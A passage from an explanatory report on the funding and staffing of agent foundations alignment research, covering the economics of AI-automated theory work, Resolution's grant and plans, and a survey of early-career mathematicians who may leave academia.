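| 60% | 33 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 130 | 10 |

Partial automation makes each capable theorist more valuable. If AI does 90% of the work, finding one more person who can do the remaining 10% adds as much as hiring ten theorists did before. The shortage of people disappears only if AI can do all of the work. This calculation leaves out the time people need to understand what AI produces, which may be considerable if proofs run to millions of lines.

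Money buys research directly until the theorists have all the computing they can use. If each of the thirteen theorists can pose 20 precise questions a year, and each answer costs $20,000 including failed attempts, the computing would cost $400,000 per theorist, or $5.2 million in total. The cost per theorist is four times the LTFF's usual stipend, but the total is only about 3% of Resolution's grant, so a large organisation would soon need more good questions. An independent theorist with a $40,000 grant would still be short of money, because the whole grant would pay for only two answers and leave nothing to live on.

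Resolution is the largest attempt to automate this research. It plans to build "semiautomated alignment theory", as quoted in NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures 160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*. Resolution argues that theory allows more automation because a principled approach provides better ways to filter research directions. With the shutdown button, for example, researchers could list every requirement a good definition must meet, and AI could generate thousands of candidates and discard those that fail. But if the list left out a requirement, as the early proposal left out the one about the spare part, many bad definitions would pass.

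By August, Resolution had merged with the research group Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445*. Resolution doesn't seem to have published results from automated theory yet. The anonymous regrantor on Habryka's platform also wants to fund work that gets automated systems to develop theory for superintelligence, not only make small experimental improvements. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* gives no budget for this work.

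### Mathematicians who may leave mathematics

AI may also increase the number of people available for conceptual research by making academic mathematics less attractive. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October, so the share might be higher now.

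The survey wasn't meant to be rigorous. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The 70% would include anyone whose chance of staying had fallen from 95% to 90%, as well as anyone who had decided to quit.

Still, 70% is about 186 people. If one in twenty of them tried agent foundations, that would be nine people, compared with the thirteen already in its organisations. The survey also reached only a small part of the world's young mathematicians. Moving established scientists to a new topic is expensive partly because of what they give up, and these respondents may now feel they have less to lose.

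Many mathematicians chose the field because they enjoy proving things. One respondent might prefer to leave rather than do the "maximum AI" version of mathematics, and alignment theory may soon be done in much the same way. Another respondent now spent more time formulating problems, but expected AI to be better at that too within about a year. People who are good at proofs may also not be good at definitions, and AI companies will be competing for the same people.

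There is little evidence that mathematicians are moving into alignment. The survey's published sample, a random half or so of the written answers, includes 29 about careers. One of these came from someone considering a move into AI safety if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could make a difference, but it doesn't mention theory. In October, 32 mathematicians met at a Harvard summit, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends partnerships with companies and governments to advance AI safety, among other aims. AFFINE's organisers could look for an early sign of movement by counting the mathematicians who apply to their January seminar.

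AI might make it easier to train those who do enter the field. One respondent found it probably at least as helpful as their advisor. Another felt that asking AI to explain papers was making them "stupider", because each time they skipped the struggle of working through a paper, doing so became harder the next time. A newcomer to agent foundations could ask a model about the five-and-ten problem at any hour, but might still need a mentor to notice if they were working on the wrong question.

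Choosing between these applicants could be harder than before. Mathematicians could once show their ability quickly by publishing theorems, but one respondent asked how a hiring committee would know they were smart if AI could replicate their papers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, and propose relying more on talks, discussions, oral exams and joint work when hiring. Funders could do the same, but it would take a lot of specialists' time. If 200 mathematicians applied for grants in agent foundations and a specialist had to talk with each for ten hours, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one theorist's work.
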